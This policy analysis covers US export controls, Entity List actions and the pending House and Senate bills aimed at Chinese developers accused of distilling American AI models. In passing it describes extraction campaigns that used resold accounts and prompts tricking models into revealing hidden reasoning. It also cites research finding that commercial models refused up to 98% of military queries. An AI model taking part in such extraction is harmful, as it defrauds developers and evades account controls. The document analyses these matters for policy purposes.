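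The new rule depends on where a customer has its headquarters, so it treats Zhipu like DeepSeek or any other Chinese developer, and being on the Entity List now makes little difference for rented computing. BIS promises case-by-case review and exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social networks.

**Zhipu's own models.** BIS advises that a listing does not prohibit purchases from the listed company, though buyers should be careful if the goods might be American in origin. Anyone can therefore download and run Zhipu's GLM models. Using them through Zhipu's own service is riskier for an American company, because a programmer who pastes unpublished source code into a prompt sends it to a listed company, and that transfer may require a licence. Running the downloaded model on the American company's own servers avoids the transfer.

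The 2025 entry lists Zhipu AI and Beijing Knowledge Atlas Technology as other names for the parent company. *智谱：公司英文名称已变更为Z.AI Co,Ltd* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that the company changed its English name to Z.AI Co., Ltd. in July 2026. The restrictions still apply after a name change, but a supplier whose screening software holds only the old names could fail to flag an order from the company.

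New subsidiaries are a bigger gap. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. It suspended that rule in November 2025, during a trade truce with China, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension through 10 January 2027. Until then the listing doesn't automatically cover a subsidiary Zhipu set up after January 2025, although BIS can still act against one that serves as a front.

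### Zhipu after the listing

Zhipu kept releasing models. It published the weights of GLM-4.5 in July 2025 and GLM-5 in February 2026, and by the autumn it was preparing another flagship, GLM-5.5.

Its revenue also kept growing, at almost the same rate in 2025 as before the listing and then faster in 2026. Revenue grew by an average of 130% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to headlines collected in DoNews' *智谱AI*. In 2025, its first year on the list, revenue rose by 131.9% to 724 million yuan. The Information's *Chinese AI Model Firm Z.ai’s API Sales Surge in First Half* reports revenue of 954 million yuan ($142 million) for the first half of 2026, nearly five times as much as a year earlier. Most of the increase came from online access to its models. Revenue from that access rose more than 27-fold, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026),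 though the company still lost money.

Being on the Entity List has not deterred investors in Zhipu. The company went public in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, less than a year after it was added to the list, at HK$116.20 a share. On 1 September the shares traded at HK$1,230, more than ten times as much. Zhipu also hopes to raise about 15 billion yuan by selling shares in Shanghai. On 14 September, six days after US agencies issued an advisory accusing the company of distillation, TechNode's *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (2026) reported that it had raised about $5 billion, including about $2 billion from new shares. Investors may have committed their money before the advisory, but they had known about the Entity List for 20 months.

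This is not very surprising, because the Entity List doesn't prohibit people from buying a company's shares or stop the company from selling to Chinese customers. Other US rules do limit some American investment in Chinese AI. Blocking sanctions would have deterred investors much more.

Zhipu seems to have dealt with the chip restrictions partly by buying Chinese chips. TechNode's *Zhipu's API User Base Nears 7 Million* (2026) reported in August that the company had added more than 50,000 Chinese AI chips. Many of them may be used to answer requests from the roughly two million registered users it had gained since early July. It is easier to run a finished model on weaker or less familiar chips than to train a new one on them. Zhipu says it trained GLM-Image, an image generator it released in January 2026, entirely on Chinese chips from Huawei, but training a flagship language model is a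 much larger job.

American companies' own restrictions brought Zhipu some business. When Anthropic tightened its ban on Chinese customers in September 2025, Zhipu offered them free tokens, cheap plans and a service that accepted the same commands as Claude, so they could switch by changing one web address in their software. Zhipu's own staff evidently kept gaining access to American models after the listing, since the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to the company took place a year and a half later.

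### Whether the listing deterred anything

Zhipu's growth disproves the strongest claim for the Entity List, that it cripples a Chinese AI developer, but the listing may still have held Zhipu back. Demand for AI models, especially for programming, rose very quickly in 2025 and 2026, and Zhipu might have grown even faster if it hadn't been listed. It might also have bought H200s, or released GLM-5.5 on time. MLex expected the listing to damage international cooperation, and Zhipu's accounts wouldn't show partnerships that foreign companies decided against.

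The case is an even weaker test of whether a listing deters extraction, because the government never told Zhipu that extraction was the problem. Zhipu could not have met the stated condition for removal by stopping extraction, and continuing it would not obviously have made the listing worse. The government had also already used one of its main penalties against Zhipu for a different reason.

The listing may have made extraction more attractive. A developer that is short of chips has to economise on training, and one way to do so is to train on good worked answers from a stronger model. The US agencies say that DeepSeek used distillation to cut its computing and research costs. There is no direct evidence that Zhipu reasoned this way, and five companies not on the Entity List allegedly extracted capabilities too, so the listing was not necessary for extraction to happen.

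Comparing Zhipu with those five doesn't help much either. The agencies named all six because they believed all six were extracting capabilities, so a company that had stopped, or never started, would not be in the group. If a Chinese developer saw what happened to Zhipu and decided to stay away from American models, deterrence would have worked, but the agencies would have no reason to name that developer in an advisory.

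A listing expressly for extraction, with published conditions for removal, would be a much better test. Anthropic and OpenAI could count the queries they attributed to the company in the six months before and after the listing, and compare the change with that at unlisted companies. They would have to allow for distillers hiding their activity better in response, and for changes in their own defences. If the government had listed Zhipu for extraction in October, when Anthropic announced its new safeguards, observers could easily have credited the listing with the drop in harvesting that Anthropic reported.

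## DeepSeek's listing, approved and then held back

In 2025 the US government's End-User Review Committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, according to Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*. The Commerce Department still hadn't published the listings when the story came out on 16 June 2026. Two people familiar with the matter said the Trump administration was trying to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

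The committee's vote doesn't bind suppliers until Commerce publishes it. An American company could therefore keep selling DeepSeek basic servers without the licence it would have needed to sell them to Zhipu.

### Companies waiting for publication

At least 75 of the companies worked on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models, one of Reuters' sources said. Several others were included for supplying Russian drones that turned up in Poland in September 2025. The source thought listing obscure companies like these was even more important, because American suppliers may not know what they do. Holding back the whole group to avoid a quarrel over DeepSeek also kept the drone suppliers off the blacklist, although the reason for listing them had nothing to do with AI.

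Several people told Reuters that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, the Commerce Department's export bureau, had tried since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese companies. BIS did not comment on DeepSeek or directly explain the delay.

The story depends on anonymous sources, but anyone can check that the listings had stopped. In *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, Koren and Spicher (2026) counted one round of additions every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, and none from October 2025 to 26 June 2026. At the earlier pace, BIS would have published about seven rounds in those eight months.

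### The case against DeepSeek

Reuters did not report the committee's reasons for approving DeepSeek's listing. It repeated a senior State Department official's 2025 allegations that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get advanced American chips illegally. The State Department votes on the committee, so these allegations were probably among the reasons.

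Extraction may not have been a reason for the committee's vote to list DeepSeek. Reuters mentions it separately, as something Anthropic and OpenAI alleged in 2026, after the committee had approved the listing. OpenAI had begun raising the allegation privately in 2025, so the committee may have heard about it, but there is no public evidence that it influenced the vote.

"Supported" could mean many things. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so a Chinese military laboratory could run them without DeepSeek's help or knowledge. The accusation would be much more serious if DeepSeek had adapted a model for a military customer or handed its users' data to an intelligence agency. The shell-company allegation is more specific, and investigators could check it against shipping and company records. It also fits one of the regulation's examples of grounds for a listing.

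DeepSeek has little recourse while the listing remains unpublished. It can't ask the committee for removal because it isn't on the list, and a court might well find that there is no final decision to review. But customers and investors can still act on the Reuters story.

### Lists on both sides of the trade truce

The listings stopped when the United States and China agreed a truce in their trade war. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. According to Koren and Spicher, Commerce then paused export-control actions affecting China and suspended its affiliates rule, which extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. They estimate that the rule covered about 20,000 additional companies in China alone.

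China also has an unreliable entity list, which it can use to bar a foreign company from trading with China and making new investments there. A separate export-control list prohibits exporters from sending listed companies dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The US and Chinese governments have repeatedly imposed and suspended measures in response to each other.

| Date | United States | China |
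|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Raises tariffs sharply | Puts 11 US entities on its unreliable entity list and 16 on its export-control list |
| September and October 2025 | Issues the affiliates rule | Announces much wider controls on rare earths |
| November 2025 | Suspends the affiliates rule for a year | Suspends the new rare-earth controls for a year |
| June 2026 | Adds more than 60 companies to the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies | Adds 10 US entities to its export-control list |
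| November 2026 | Extends the affiliates rule's suspension to 10 January 2027 | Extends the suspension of its April 2025 listings by two months |

The events of June 2026 suggest that Kessler had reason to worry. TechInsights' *Compliance Monitor Commentary* (2026) dates the Pentagon's update to 8 June and counts 188 companies on the list, including CXMT. The Pentagon's list mainly limits defence purchasing and is milder than the Entity List, but China still retaliated two weeks later by adding 10 American companies to its export control list. They included MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which the United States is counting on to reduce its dependence on Chinese minerals. Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026) reports that a ministry spokesperson expressly linked the measure to the Pentagon's additions. Publishing more than 100 Entity List additions at once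 could have provoked a stronger response.

China's suspensions also leave its officials with considerable control. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) explains that Chinese companies may apply to do business with the 11 entities covered by the suspension, and that officials approve eligible applications. These American companies can trade with China again, but officials must approve each deal.

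The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026. The day before, China in effect extended it by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). Kessler had already signed the matching American extension. His notice doesn't mention the truce or explain the new date. If neither government acts before about 10 January, the affiliates rule and China's April 2025 measures will return at almost the same time.

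The affiliates rule matters for DeepSeek because of the alleged shell companies. With the rule in force, a listing would automatically cover a Singaporean subsidiary if DeepSeek owned at least half of it, but might not cover a shell company that a friendly businessman owned on paper.

### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, Zhipu was still the only one of the six companies in the September advisory known to be on the Entity List. The latest additions, published on 25 November, were Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that buys and rents out Nvidia chips, and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the official reason, a "significant risk" that the companies would be or become involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users. Commerce did not say that any diversion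 had occurred.

These listings can still hurt a Chinese developer. One of the seven companies, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor, according to a New York Times report cited by The Business Times. By listing Speedmatrix, Commerce could disrupt Alibaba's supply of computing power without accusing Alibaba of anything.

Malaysia almost immediately advised its data centre operators not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them services, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). The Entity List doesn't itself prohibit a Malaysian landlord from renting space to Megaspeed. Listing a company can therefore do more damage abroad than the American restrictions require, which makes a mistake in the listing more harmful.

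### Restricting every Chinese developer instead

The November rule on rented computing power let Commerce restrict the six companies without naming them. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The rule limits large data centres that serve Chinese customers. It also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from the chip licence requirement if the exporter meets certain reporting conditions.

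| | Listing DeepSeek | The November rule |
|---|---|---|
| What officials must show | Specific facts about DeepSeek's conduct or the risk it poses | Nothing about conduct; the test is where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters |
| Companies affected | DeepSeek | All companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo |
| What it restricts | Potentially everything under US export rules, but generally not rented computing power | Advanced chips and related items, including their use to serve Chinese customers from abroad |
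| Recourse | DeepSeek can ask the committee to remove it | A supplier can apply for a licence; the Chinese customer cannot ask for an exemption |

The evidence differs greatly. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using advanced Nvidia servers in Thailand. To list Moonshot for this, the committee would need facts about particular servers and who supplied them. Under the November rule, a supplier needs a licence for a large enough data centre in Thailand if it knows that Moonshot will be the customer, because Moonshot has its headquarters in China. US export rules treat awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a supplier can't avoid the requirement by declining to ask.

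Much of the investigation therefore falls to data centres and chip sellers, which BIS expects to check for direct and indirect Chinese ownership. An innocent Singaporean customer could lose access to computing power because a salesperson misunderstood who owned its parent company.

A rule based on headquarters also does not reward good behaviour. A Chinese developer that has never queried an American model faces the same restrictions as DeepSeek, even though BIS includes "algorithmic theft" among the threats that advanced computing could support. The developer could try to move its headquarters, but its ultimate parent would also have to be outside China.

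Chinese developers have few ways to challenge the rule. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the bureau issued it without the usual advance notice and comment. Anyone can comment until 19 January 2027, but the rule is already in force. Data centre operators may have more to argue about, because Morrison Foerster considers some of the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier data centre deals "contestable". A company that supplied computing power to Chinese customers before November could dispute those statements if the bureau tried to penalise it.

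### What the restrictions cost

Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the company expects this interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. But this is a worst case, because the rule allows licences and does not restrict smaller amounts of computing power.

DeepSeek's final training run for V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips. The rule allows about 760 similar chips at one data centre without a licence. Running day and night, they could do the same work in about five months. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has roughly four times as many parameters as V3, so training a model comparable to K3 with that many chips would probably take far too long.

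A developer could rent a smaller amount at each of several data centres, but Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds together sites that are networked to work as one. Separate sites work well enough for answering customers' questions, since each can run its own copy of a finished model. They are much less useful for training one large model, because the chips must constantly exchange results. The rule should therefore hinder training more than everyday use.

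Z.AI had hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of the year. One person told The Business Times that the rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later, adding to the delay the person blamed partly on American companies' defences against distillation. Z.AI still released GLM-5.4, an upgrade of an older 750-billion-parameter model, on 23 November. The company says design changes let the new model match models with two to three trillion parameters.

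These accounts are useful but not very strong evidence. The sources are anonymous, and a company that wants licences, or more support from Beijing, may benefit from making the restrictions sound severe. GLM-5.5 was due in November, so a rule that took effect on the 19th can hardly explain why it first fell behind schedule. The companies' defences more plausibly caused that delay.

Some of the cost falls on countries that had no part in extraction. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*), and projects that depend on Chinese demand are now at risk.

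### Whether holding back gives bargaining power

A government may gain more from a listing before publishing it than after. The committee has already approved DeepSeek's listing, so Commerce could act quickly if China broke the truce. Beijing has known this since at least June, which gives it a reason to keep its own measures suspended. *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (Global Times, 2026) reports that Chinese experts called the delay, if true, a positive signal. If the delay helped keep rare earths flowing to American factories, it may have been worth more than denying DeepSeek some ordinary hardware.

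But Reuters' sources say that officials feared escalation, not that they demanded something in return for restraint. No public account shows that China promised to curb extraction or that Washington asked it to. Analysts in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) say Trump gained little from his three meetings with Xi in 2026. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the Shenzhen meeting left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

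The November rule also weakens the argument that restraint was necessary. The administration announced it three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the rule restricts many more companies than DeepSeek's listing would have. China's Commerce Ministry said it departed from what the two leaders had agreed and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The meeting still went ahead. Beijing may mind a general rule less than a public accusation against a company it is proud of, but US officials were evidently willing to risk some anger for a measure they thought important enough.

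A threat to list DeepSeek can discourage extraction only if extraction makes a listing more likely. Suppose DeepSeek expects a listing to cost it $500 million, and puts the chance of one at 40% if it extracts and 35% if it doesn't. Extraction then adds $25 million to its expected costs, which may be less than extraction saves it on research. Extraction would add nothing to those costs if a trade deal reduced both chances to zero, or if trade talks collapsed and both chances rose to 90%.

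The little evidence available fits this reasoning. Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek more than 12 million exchanges with Claude over 14 days in July, weeks after Reuters reported the pending listing. This is a poor test of deterrence because the reported grounds for the listing were military support and chip smuggling. DeepSeek had no reason to think that it could prevent the listing by not extracting capabilities from Claude.

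Delay also makes the list less useful for enforcement. Koren and Spicher found that six of the seven US export enforcement actions from January to late June 2026 involved Entity List violations. Companies change their names and suppliers to evade the list. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that trade policy was "overshadowing the use of a critical national security tool".

Holding back the listing may well have protected American manufacturers from retaliation, but it is a bad way to discourage extraction. Commerce could keep some of its bargaining power by publishing a listing that takes effect later and stating what the company must do to prevent that. This would risk retaliation, but DeepSeek would know the accusation and have time to answer it. Commerce could also publish the drone suppliers' listings without waiting to publish DeepSeek's.

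If the truce ends in January, Commerce could publish DeepSeek's listing without any new evidence about the company. Customers and investors would probably assume that DeepSeek had just done something wrong, even though the committee approved the listing in 2025 and only the trade talks had changed since then.

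## The bill for a public list of model extraction attackers

The Commerce Department can already put a company on the Entity List for extraction if it can explain the harm to national security, but no law requires it to investigate an accusation or publish what it finds. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), H.R. 8283, would require both. It would also create a public list of offenders, order a vote on adding some of them to the Entity List, and let the President block their property.

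Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the bill on 15 April 2026. A week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0, according to the committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). The committee's only change, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to H.R. 8283* (2026), transfers the State Department's tasks under the bill to the Commerce Department and keeps the original definition of the offence.

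The bill was still pending in mid-November, and Hansen (2026) was urging Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Just Security had suggested in May that the bill might become part of the annual defence bill. MeriTalk reported that the House passed its version of that bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate was stuck on its own. If H.R. 8283 isn't law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

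### Reasons for a new law

The best argument for the bill is that existing law is poorly suited to extraction. The House Select Committee on the CCP, whose chairman, John Moolenaar, co-sponsored the bill, wants the government to treat extraction as industrial espionage. But the committee concedes that some of the conduct it calls stealing "exploits newer seams that existing law does not always reach cleanly". A statute that defined the offence would at least make clear to Chinese companies what they had to stop doing, which Zhipu's listing did not.

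FDD Action's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), an endorsement from an advocacy group, argues that extraction lets Chinese companies get around the controls on chips, and that the bill's penalties would make extraction cost more than it yields. Whether they would depends on which penalty is imposed. Zhipu's sales and fundraising grew quickly while it was on the Entity List, so the threat of a listing may not deter its competitors much. Blocking sanctions would cost them far more.

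Hansen hopes the bill will give the United States more time to develop its models safely. Whether it does depends on how much extraction speeds up Chinese developers, which nobody outside those companies has measured.

Some support for the bill rests on confusing distillation with the copying of model weights and architectures. A distiller gets neither, but WIRX's *Huizenga legislation seeks to prevent theft of AI technology from US firms* describes the bill as a response to such copying, and the bill's own statement of purpose also mentions weights and architectures. The bill's definition of the offence is better because it deals with querying a model.

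American developers also have a commercial interest in the list. They worry that cheaper and less safe copies will take their customers, according to a Bloomberg report cited in PYMNTS's *Chinese AI Firms Could Face Penalties for Copying US Models*. That interest doesn't undermine the security argument, but they would supply much of the evidence against their competitors.

### The assessment, and who would do it

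Commerce would have 180 days after the bill became law to determine which "entities of concern" had extracted capabilities from American closed models, and which were account resellers. It would work with the other agencies on the Operating Committee for Export Policy, which normally settles disputes over export licences.

Officials would also have to identify any foreign government agency that had given material help. This would improve on the September advisory, which said only that Beijing was likely aware of the campaigns. Other required items include the number of attempted attacks over the previous two calendar years, the locations of resellers' offices and data centres, the harm to the United States, and a strategy for working with allies.

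By day 210, Commerce would send its findings to two congressional committees and publish guidance on detecting and preventing extraction. The report to Congress would be unclassified but could have a classified annex. Commerce would update it annually for three years. IAPS wants updates at least annually for five years because models develop quickly. Even with yearly updates, a rise as steep as the one Anthropic recorded for DeepSeek between February and July 2026 could go unreported until the next update.

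Just Security expects the assessment to establish how much each Chinese developer relies on distillation. That would be its most valuable finding, but the bill doesn't explicitly require it. Officials could describe StepFun's methods and estimate the damage to American companies without working out how much distillation had improved StepFun's models.

Commerce would also set up a confidential channel through which model owners could voluntarily report attacks and resellers. The bill provides for information to pass only from the owners to Commerce. Just Security presumes that Commerce would share information in return. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) treats such sharing as required, but neither the introduced text nor the committee's amendment requires it. IAPS also notes that the bill doesn't expressly let Commerce pass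 companies' reports to other agencies. The agencies that advise the President on sanctions would need those reports.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that the bill would cost $35 million over 2026–2031, or about $7 million a year, and add work equivalent to five full-time employees. Five people can run a reporting platform and write an annual report, but they can't trace the thousands of accounts in even one large campaign to their real users. Unless intelligence agencies do much of the investigating with their existing staff, the assessment will depend heavily on what American developers choose to report.

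### Three penalties with three time limits

| Measure | Who decides | Whom it covers | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers List | Commerce, with other export-control agencies | Companies and people that conducted or directed extraction in the past year | Yes |
| Entity List | End-User Review Committee, by majority vote | Extractors and resellers active after the first assessment, plus affiliates linked by at least 50% ownership | The committee must vote, but can vote no |
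| Blocking sanctions | The President | Extractors and resellers, whenever they acted | No |

The time limit on the Entity List vote is odd because the required vote covers only attacks that happen after officials complete the assessment. Suppose the President signs the bill on 31 December 2026. The assessment would be due by 29 June 2027 and the vote by 29 July. If officials take the full 180 days for the assessment, the vote can cover at most 30 days of conduct, and a company that Commerce catches in May would escape it. The bill sets no deadline for voting on anyone who offends later.

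The wording seems more likely to be a drafting mistake than an attempt to give companies a chance to stop, because none of the supporters' statements mention a grace period and the Senate's version of the bill doesn't have one. DeepSeek and Moonshot could still be listed, because the committee could vote on their earlier conduct under the existing regulations.

The Attackers List has a different time limit. With the same dates, an assessment finished on 29 June 2027 would cover activity back to late June 2026. DeepSeek could be listed for the campaign that Anthropic dates to July 2026. StepFun could not be listed unless its campaign had continued, because the September advisory dates it to late 2025 and early 2026. Listing is the mildest penalty, but the President could still impose the harshest, blocking StepFun's property, because blocking has no time limit.

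The bill is also unclear about how long a name would stay on the list. Commerce would publish the list "for up to 5 years", but the list is supposed to show attacks from the past year. A company that stopped its attacks in July 2026 might come off at the next update, or its name might stay online until 2032.

### What counts as an attack

Under the bill, a "model extraction attack" means extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The person doing it must also do at least one of the following:

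- get round access controls, identity checks or country limits;
- use false or unauthorised credentials;
- break terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to train another model.

Breaking the terms is therefore enough, even if the customer uses its own name and sends only a few queries. The model must be closed and American-owned, so Moonshot's alleged use of GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download, would not count.

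Officials could infer the purpose of the queries from their volume, pattern and timing, their concentration on particular capabilities, the use of coordinated accounts, and any overlap with another model's development. These are sensible clues, but innocent companies can produce all of them. For example, a company in Seoul might compare its new model with Claude just before launch by sending 200,000 coding and maths questions in a week, through several accounts to save time. Even if it only recorded the scores and trained nothing on Claude's answers, its traffic would look very much like distillation.

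The inference clause also covers only the purpose of the queries. It doesn't help officials decide who sent them.

Three hypothetical companies show how far the definition extends. A lab in Shenzhen buys 400 Claude accounts from a reseller and trains a chatbot on the answers. A start-up in Paris opens one account in its own name, pays with a company card, and trains a competing chatbot on 50,000 answers, which the terms forbid. A company in Austin, Texas, does the same.

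| | Shenzhen lab | Paris start-up | Austin company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evades country limits or uses false credentials | Yes | No | No |
| Breaks the terms on training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carries out a "model extraction attack" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is an "entity of concern" | Yes, because of where it is | Yes, because of what it does | No, because it isn't foreign |
| Faces the bill's penalties | Yes | Yes | No |

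France isn't a country of concern under the bill, which names China and Russia and lets Commerce add others from a list of countries under US arms embargoes. But the bill also makes any foreign company an entity of concern if it "is conducting or attempting to conduct" an attack. Because that wording is in the present tense, the Paris start-up can argue that it is no longer an entity of concern if it stops before the assessment. The Shenzhen lab can't make that argument, because its location in China is enough to make it an entity of concern.

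The Austin company would face only a ban or a lawsuit from Anthropic. The same would apply to xAI for the distillation that Musk admitted. Advocates of sanctions argue that American courts can't easily reach people in China. That is a good reason to treat the Shenzhen lab differently from the Austin company, but a much weaker reason to treat the Paris start-up differently, because Anthropic could sue it for breach of contract.

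Officials would probably leave the Paris start-up alone. The CBO expects the bill to affect very few additional people and companies. But an American provider could still threaten to report a small foreign competitor to Commerce, and the competitor might give in rather than risk a listing.

In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Maldonado objects that terms of service are private contracts that vary between companies and change often. She wants Congress to narrow the definition to intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction, which would exclude the Paris start-up but still cover the Shenzhen lab. The narrower definition would miss few Chinese companies, because Anthropic doesn't sell to them and they usually have to disguise who they are to get an account.

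Neither definition clearly covers SenseTime, which Anthropic says bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. The House bill covers "querying" that breaks the rules, and SenseTime didn't query Claude to get those transcripts. The Senate version refers to "extraction", which might be broad enough to include buying transcripts.

### Resellers

The bill defines a "fraudulent account network provider" as a foreign reseller that knowingly provides accounts that let entities of concern get round a model owner's country limits. The reseller doesn't have to help anyone train a model. Any foreign person in China is an entity of concern, so the definition includes a Shanghai reseller whose customers are students using Claude to improve their English. The President could block that reseller's property. The Entity List vote would cover only resellers that facilitate extraction. The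 bill exempts services that only disguise users' locations so that they can reach the internet for free expression.

An independent reseller in Singapore would be harder to sanction. The blocking power covers only entities of concern, so the government would have to show that the reseller was under Chinese or Russian direction or was carrying out an attack. The Entity List clause is broader and might still cover the reseller. The Attackers List covers only those who conduct or direct attacks, so it would omit most resellers, even though their names would be useful to other American developers.

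### How blocking sanctions would work

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President block foreign property after he declares a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad. H.R. 8283 doesn't waive this requirement, so he would probably have to declare an emergency or rely on one already in force. A 2015 executive order already allows the Treasury to block the property of people who steal trade secrets through computer networks for commercial advantage. The bill would mostly give the President a clearer definition and Congress's support.

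If the Treasury blocked Moonshot, American banks would have to freeze any money they held for the company, which Moonshot would still own but couldn't spend. American customers couldn't pay for Kimi, and American cloud companies couldn't host Moonshot's systems. The same restrictions would apply to any company at least half owned by Moonshot. They would also interfere with Moonshot's business outside the United States, because dollar payments between two foreign companies usually pass through an American bank. Anyone who wilfully broke the sanctions could face up to 20 years in prison.

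The bill exempts food, medicine, humanitarian aid and US intelligence work, among other things. IEEPA exempts "informational materials", such as books and films. Lawyers could argue over whether a model's weights count, and the answer would affect whether Americans could keep downloading a blocked company's models.

The CBO estimates that the bill would cost American businesses well below $214 million a year, its threshold for a significant burden on the private sector. That is plausible if the President blocks a small lab, but much less so if he blocks Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York and whose marketplaces supply many American retailers. The CBO published its estimate in May, before Anthropic and the US agencies accused Alibaba of extraction.

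### The 2022 Act and trade secrets

Sanctions are also available under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. It requires the President to report annually on foreign individuals and companies that have knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of Americans' trade secrets that seriously threatens national security or the economy. He must impose at least five penalties on each company he identifies, unless he waives them in the national interest. The penalties he can choose from include blocking the company's property, adding it to the Entity List and limiting its loans from American banks.

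The government has rarely used this law. In February 2026 the State Department applied it, apparently for the first time, to Operation Zero, a Russian broker of hacking tools. A former executive of an American defence contractor had sold the broker tools stolen from his employer.

Unreleased hacking tools are clearly trade secrets, but a model's answers are much harder to fit into the definition because any customer can read them. Under federal law, a trade secret must be valuable because other people don't know it, and its owner must take reasonable measures to keep it secret. The law also allows reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it.

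A developer would have a better case over reasoning that it hides from customers. Anthropic encrypts Claude's full reasoning, and distillers allegedly tricked the model into revealing it. A developer could also cite *Compulife Software v. Newman*, in which a federal appeals court held in 2020 that copying insurance quotes in bulk could be misappropriation even though anyone could look up individual quotes. But Compulife's quotes came from an existing database, whereas a model generates its answers on request.

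IAPS wants Congress to deem the entities identified under H.R. 8283 to have engaged in activity connected to significant theft of trade secrets. This would help make the 2022 Act's penalties available without proof that the answers were secret. It would also treat the Paris start-up as connected to trade-secret theft for breaking its provider's terms. If Congress adopts the amendment, it should first adopt Maldonado's narrower definition or limit the amendment to hidden reasoning obtained by deception.

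### Whether sanctions should be automatic

Just Security prefers H.R. 8283's optional sanctions because the President can delay them, attach conditions or use them in negotiations. If the sanctions were automatic, a Chinese company would gain nothing by promising to stop extracting models.

Four senators from both parties introduced a tougher version on 5 August. The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act, defines an attack in almost the same way but makes the penalties mandatory. Commerce "shall" add identified attackers to the Entity List, and the President "shall" block their property. The Office of Senator Bill Hagerty's *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026) says the bill would "authorize" penalties, which makes it sound much milder than it is.

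| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Committee votes on attacks after the first assessment | Commerce must add attackers from the first assessment too |
| Blocking sanctions | Optional | Compulsory |
| Waiver | Not needed | President certifies the national interest to Congress and explains why |
| Attackers List | Published for up to five years | No limit on publication |

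DeepSeek's stalled listing is a good argument for the Senate's approach. Under the BLADE Act, the President could still spare DeepSeek during trade talks, but he would have to give Congress his reasons in writing, possibly with a classified annex. This would preserve most of the bargaining power that Just Security values and make it harder to delay a listing indefinitely without explanation.

But compulsory penalties make the broad definition much more dangerous. If Commerce identified the Paris start-up as an attacker, the President would have to block its property unless he told Congress that sparing it was in the national interest. Officials can quietly ignore a minor breach under the House bill but have less freedom to do so under the Senate bill, which therefore needs a much narrower definition.

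The BLADE Act also counts anyone in the United States, and any company organised under American law, as a US person. A Chinese developer's Delaware subsidiary would therefore escape the penalties for its own queries, though officials could still pursue the parent if it had directed those queries.

### Amendments on research, sharing and compliance

Maldonado wants explicit protection for open-source development, academic research and security testing. This matters mostly for researchers outside the United States, because the bill covers only foreign entities. A university in Toronto that distilled Claude for a paper, against the terms of service, would count as an attacker. But a Chinese company could exploit an exemption by asking a friendly university to do its distillation. Congress could limit the exemption to researchers who use accounts in their own names and publish their methods.

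Maldonado also wants the government to explain how its own AI development fits with the bill. The Defense Department's 2026 AI strategy calls for models without usage limits that might hinder lawful military work, and she cites research in which commercial models refused up to 98% of relevant military queries. The military therefore has an incentive to train models not to refuse such queries. The bill covers only foreign entities, not American agencies, but an explanation would still help American diplomats, whom Beijing already accuses of a double standard.

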